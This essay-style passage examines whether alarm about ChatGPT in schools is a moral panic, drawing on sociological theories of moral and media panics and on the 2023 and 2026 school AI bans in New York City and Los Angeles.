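A calculator does only the arithmetic in the middle of a problem. The student still has to set up the calculation and decide whether an answer such as 600 grams makes sense. With a chatbot, she can paste in the question and copy a complete explanation without knowing what the question was about. She can do the same with an essay assignment, where a calculator is no use.

The ALEKS records support this. Students had calculators throughout the ten years the records cover, but began to speed through word problems only after ChatGPT came out.

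Osano, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, argues that calculators were safe because students learned the basics before using them, and because the machines could do only arithmetic. Students still had to learn to set up a model, prove a theorem and explain a result, all of which a chatbot can attempt. Osano adds that a calculator is reliable within its range and does nothing outside it, while a chatbot can make fluent mistakes that a beginner won't notice. Reliability is now less of a concern in school math, where chatbots rarely make mistakes, but as chatbots improve, they can do more of the work students are supposed to learn.

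Adapting tests to chatbots is also harder than adapting them to calculators. When schools allowed calculators in exams, they stopped testing arithmetic but could still test whether students knew what to calculate. An exam that allows a chatbot may leave students very little to show. Teachers can set harder tasks, such as finding the errors in a chatbot's answer, but a good chatbot can often find them too. So the exams that allowed calculators are a poor model for most exams today.

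The calculator studies also took place in classrooms, where a teacher could say when to put the calculator away. Most of the worrying evidence on chatbots comes from students working without supervision. Experiments in supervised classes have had better results on average, so the comparison with calculators may hold fairly well for a chatbot that a teacher controls.

Osano proposes two rules for university math that would restore some of the old protection. Students should learn to do a kind of work themselves before they delegate it, and they should delegate only what they can check on their own. This is roughly the order that worked for calculators, but Osano admits that nobody knows whether learning mathematics requires that order or whether it only reflects how teachers have always taught.

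Results from the Chinese county give a reason to doubt that the basics are enough. The students with the highest scores before they used AI, who presumably had the firmest basics, lost more on their exams than the weakest students. They may have known the previous year's material very well, but they were still having AI do their practice on the new material.

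## When alarm about a new technology is a moral panic

People who think critics exaggerate the danger of ChatGPT sometimes call the alarm a moral panic. In everyday arguments, the phrase means little more than "calm down". Sociologists use it for disproportionate public alarm about a supposed threat to society, and they have argued for decades about how to tell when alarm is disproportionate.

### Where the idea comes from

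Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, examined the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups that clashed at seaside resorts in the 1960s. One newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history", and there were rumors of troop reinforcements. Cohen thought such episodes tend to follow a sequence:

1. People come to see an event or a group as a threat to society's values.
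2. The mass media present it in a simplified, stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it.
4. Experts offer diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
6. The threat disappears, drops out of sight or gets worse.

Cohen calls the groups that come to represent the threat "folk devils". Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, explains that the newspapers exaggerated what the Mods and Rockers had done, predicted worse, and turned their names into symbols of danger. Journalists didn't need to conspire, because they normally look for events that disturb public order.

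A moral panic can start from a real event. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys killed a toddler near Liverpool. The judge suspected that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and newspapers suggested that the boys had watched the horror film *Child's Play 3*. The Sun staged a public burning of horror videos. Four months later a police inspector revealed that checks on the families' homes and video rentals had found neither that film nor anything like it. Cohen stresses that calling a reaction a moral panic means that people have exaggerated the event's extent or significance, not that the event didn't happen.

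### Five criteria

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda offered a checklist instead of a sequence in 1994. As Critcher summarizes it, a moral panic has five features:

- **Concern:** people worry more than before about what some group does, and polls, press coverage or lobbying show it.
- **Hostility:** people treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** at least a sizable part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious.
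- **Disproportion:** the worry is greater than the actual harm would justify.
- **Volatility:** the alarm flares up suddenly and soon dies down.

The American alarm about missing children in the 1980s shows most of these. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy in Florida in 1981, campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished or were abducted every year. Congress passed laws on the issue in 1982 and 1984. From 1985 journalists attacked the inflated claims, and attention to the issue declined.

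Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the checklist leaves out part of Cohen's idea. In a moral panic, people also search their consciences and treat the bad behavior as a symptom of something larger ("it's not just this").

### Why research keeps starting over

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner coined the term "media panic" for alarm about a new medium. According to the encyclopedia article *Media panic*, the media start and spread the discussion in such a panic, people treat the new medium as simply good or bad, and most of the worry is about children. A chapter in *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media* notes that American writers on the history of new media developed very similar models.

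Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, asks why such alarm recurs. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics. Today many parents would be glad if their children listened to radio plays. Orben compares psychologists who study such worries to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever. She divides the cycle into four stages.

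The cycle starts when a technology spreads fast and takes up a lot of children's time. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. People assume the technology affects everyone the same way and connect it to a trend that already worries them, such as youth violence. Politicians then take up the cause because defending children against an industry is popular, and blaming comic books, for example, is easier than dealing with the other possible causes of juvenile crime. They leave the search for solutions to scientists, who get funding and attention in return.

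The scientists begin almost from scratch. Orben's explanation is that they are working on a practical worry and have no shared theory for applying what they learned about radio to television, or about television to video games. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. They ask only later which children it harms, what those children are doing with it, and whether children who already have problems simply use it more. By then the technology is part of daily life and hard to change. A newer one soon attracts the worry and the research money, and scientists start again with the same broad question.

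Some of the research on chatbots fits Orben's account. The retracted meta-analysis by Wang and Fan addressed a very broad question, whether ChatGPT improves learning. Only about 3% of the papers in the Stanford collection could show cause and effect. The Chinese county study came out after most of the county's secondary students had started using AI. But some researchers got to better questions faster than Orben's account would have predicted. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Bastani and colleagues were comparing two kinds of chatbot and testing students without access to either.

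Orben's history also weakens a popular argument against worrying about ChatGPT, which is that people once said the same about radio. In Orben's account, worries about a technology usually fade because a newer one comes along, without evidence having settled them. So radio plays weren't necessarily harmless just because nobody worries about them any more. Sometimes the worriers were partly right, as with the home computers in Romania.

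### Objections to the concept

To say that alarm is out of proportion, a sociologist needs a measure of the threat that doesn't depend on her own opinion of it. Some critics think there is no such measure, and that she is only comparing other people's picture of the problem with hers. Cohen answers with an invented example in which only about 200 people a year get asylum by making false claims. Saying that the country was "flooded" with bogus asylum seekers would then be an exaggeration. Garland agrees that such facts can be checked, but thinks moral judgments are harder to settle. The debate about ChatGPT involves both facts and moral judgments. Researchers can measure how many points students lose on an exam after copying their homework, but not how wrong it is to hand in an essay somebody else wrote, so two people may agree on every number and still disagree on whether the public is overreacting.

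The label also makes it easy to dismiss a worry without looking into it. Garland notes that it is nearly always outsiders who apply it. In his example, Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, set out to show that the fear of child pornography on the web was exaggerated, but after investigating he concluded that the problem was real and neglected. The resemblance to earlier panics was a good reason to check the facts before dismissing the fear.

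Some critics want to drop the concept of moral panic. According to Critcher, two who had studied the American alarm about LSD in the 1960s called the concept "virtually useless" as a guide to analysis. Goode replied that the LSD alarm did involve stereotyping, exaggeration and bogus claims, and that sociologists should keep a term for that.

Fears about chatbots are also probably not all *moral* ones. Garland separates moral panics, in which people feel that their values are under attack, from fears about physical hazards such as nuclear accidents. The fear of cheating is clearly moral, but the fear of learning loss is more like fear of a hazard, since someone can be alarmed by falling exam scores without disapproving of anybody.

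### The school bans of 2023 and 2026

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in its schools in December 2022, within weeks of its release, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. In May, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential, and by August Los Angeles was looking into more permissive rules. Neither the blocks nor the reversals could rest on much research; the experiment in Turkey, for example, hadn't begun.

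Pressure to restrict AI in New York City's schools returned in 2026. In March, the New York City Department of Education (2026) published guidance on AI that one of its parent advisers called "an important milestone". According to Taitt's *No AI until high school*, the guidance set no limits by grade. In April, parents and other campaigners took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall, asking for a two-year moratorium. *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* (Bamberger) lists their concerns as privacy, cognitive development, creativity and the environment. Then 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter calling for a pause to prevent "serious damage to NYC children and their future" (ArcaMax).

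On September 2, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year ban on generative AI tools for students up to eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's public school students (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The ban includes AI tutors and general chatbots, and the city is switching off AI features in 38 programs that schools already use (Chalkbeat, *NYC’s new school AI ban explained*, 2026). The rules still allow assistive technology for students with disabilities and English learners (Gould, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026). Teachers may use AI to plan lessons, and some high school students may use a few AI platforms under supervision.

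In the same week, Los Angeles announced that it had blocked generative AI on student laptops and tablets in all grades. The school board and parents hadn't expected it (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026). The block is temporary, and the district plans to write a student AI policy during the school year (Associated Press, *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students*, 2026).

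### Did the new bans rest on better evidence?

By September 2026, officials could have read several large studies that found losses, none of which were available in January 2023. But the New York campaign began before the most alarming studies appeared. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson asked for signatures on a petition to "Mayor-elect Mamdani", so the demand dates from before January 2026. The Chinese and American studies of homework and exams appeared later in 2026.

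Another reason Mamdani gave was that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). This was a little too strong, since the studies of Coursemojo found higher state test scores among sixth-graders, though without random assignment. But the clearest gain for this age group came from a trial in Sierra Leone that Google's team helped to run. Evidence of harm is just as scarce for the youngest children. In the ALEKS records, fifth-graders didn't speed through word problems as older students did.

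When there is little evidence either way, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told the Associated Press that AI companies should have to show that their products teach effectively, are safe and don't lead to rampant cheating. Orben thinks this approach, known as the precautionary principle, is too extreme because it tends to overlook a technology's benefits. But the Numi tutor raised scores in American middle schools only slightly, if at all, so a school that gives it up for a year probably loses little. A school that would have used an AI tutor as effectively as the schools in Sierra Leone did would lose more.

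The bans also match the evidence of harm rather poorly. The largest losses were among Chinese students who used general chatbots for homework. New York's ban removes AI from school software, including tutors used with a teacher in the room, an arrangement that has had better results. It can't stop a seventh-grader from using ChatGPT at home. A ban at school may still help if it persuades parents to set rules.

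Golin thinks a year isn't nearly long enough to evaluate the technology. The city would learn more if it lifted the ban in a random half of its schools first and then compared unaided test scores. Officials have admitted they have little hard data on how much schools now use AI.

So the two rounds of bans differ less than you would expect from their dates. Officials in 2023 reacted before there was any research to use, and those in 2026 had research but made little use of it in justifying or designing their ban.

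### How well ChatGPT fits the criteria

Concern is easy to establish, since a growing majority of the students in the RAND surveys think AI harms critical thinking, and most of the professors in the Elon survey expect it to. Some of the concern is secondhand. Michael Mulgrew, the president of New York's main teachers' union, said parents were upset because "all they hear are these horror stories about A.I.", according to Taitt. Mulgrew himself called AI "a very dangerous thing". The petition, which combines privacy, creativity and the environment, partly fits the "it's not just this" pattern that Garland describes.

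The folk devil is harder to identify. Cohen writes that a successful panic needs a soft target with little power, which OpenAI and Google are not. The campaigners see schoolchildren as victims. The people who most resemble folk devils are students whom teachers suspect of cheating, especially honest ones. In 2023, a student writing in her second language could be wrongly suspected because of a detector that flagged most such essays.

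There is less consensus about AI in schools than Cohen found in the 1960s. The restrictions in Los Angeles drew mixed reactions from experts and students, according to EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026), and teachers disagree about which uses count as cheating. Garland thinks disputes between rival groups, each with its own media, have largely replaced panics in which a whole society condemns one group. The argument over AI in schools looks more like such a dispute, although a majority of New York's council agreed on a pause.

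Whether alarm is out of proportion has to be judged one claim at a time, because dismissing every fear about ChatGPT as panic is as much a mistake as treating every fear as proven. The label "moral panic" fits the headlines about "brain rot", which went far beyond a small experiment that tested nobody for lasting harm. It doesn't fit the worry about copied homework, because students in Turkey and China who let a chatbot do their practice did worse on exams.

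Alarm about ChatGPT was volatile in 2023, at least in New York, where the school system went from blocking it to wanting to embrace it in about four months. Since then, concern has mostly grown along with use. Cohen calls a permanent moral panic a contradiction in terms, because panics subside. Alarm that is still growing after four years therefore doesn't fit the term well, unless it soon subsides too.

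### Exaggerated enthusiasm

Sociologists designed these criteria to assess fears, but most of them also apply to hopes. Orben points out that people who expect a technology to save children and people who expect it to ruin them both assume that it affects everyone the same way, regardless of how they use it.

In Los Angeles, the school district's enthusiasm for AI was as volatile as its alarm and no better supported by evidence. In March 2024, seven months after its superintendent began to reconsider the ChatGPT ban, the district launched its own AI platform, Ed, which promised to "revolutionize how K-12 education is tailored to meet individual needs". The platform later failed, as Blume (2026) notes in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, and the district returned to a ban less than four years after the first one.

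Enthusiasts have also relied on exaggerated numbers. Hopes based on Wang and Fan's retracted average were probably far out of proportion to the benefit, since the gains in randomized experiments were much smaller. The hostility criterion fits enthusiasts least, because they have no real folk devil.

Supporters of the technology sometimes warn of a threat too, usually that students without AI will fall behind. Fortune (2026) describes the argument that AI in schools is a matter of economic competitiveness. Julie Samuels, who heads the tech industry group Tech:NYC, praised New York's policy but wanted high school students to get more than an hour a week with AI career tools. She cited a report that the city now has more tech jobs than the San Francisco Bay Area, but that isn't evidence that more time with the tools would help students get those jobs.

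People who dismiss every worry may be making the opposite mistake to panic, which Cohen calls denial. He distinguishes three forms of it, which in this debate might be saying that students learn as much as before, that they learn less but chatbots aren't the reason, or that chatbots are the reason but it doesn't matter. Exam data can test the first two claims. The third may be reasonable for some skills, such as spelling, depending on what people think students should be able to do alone.
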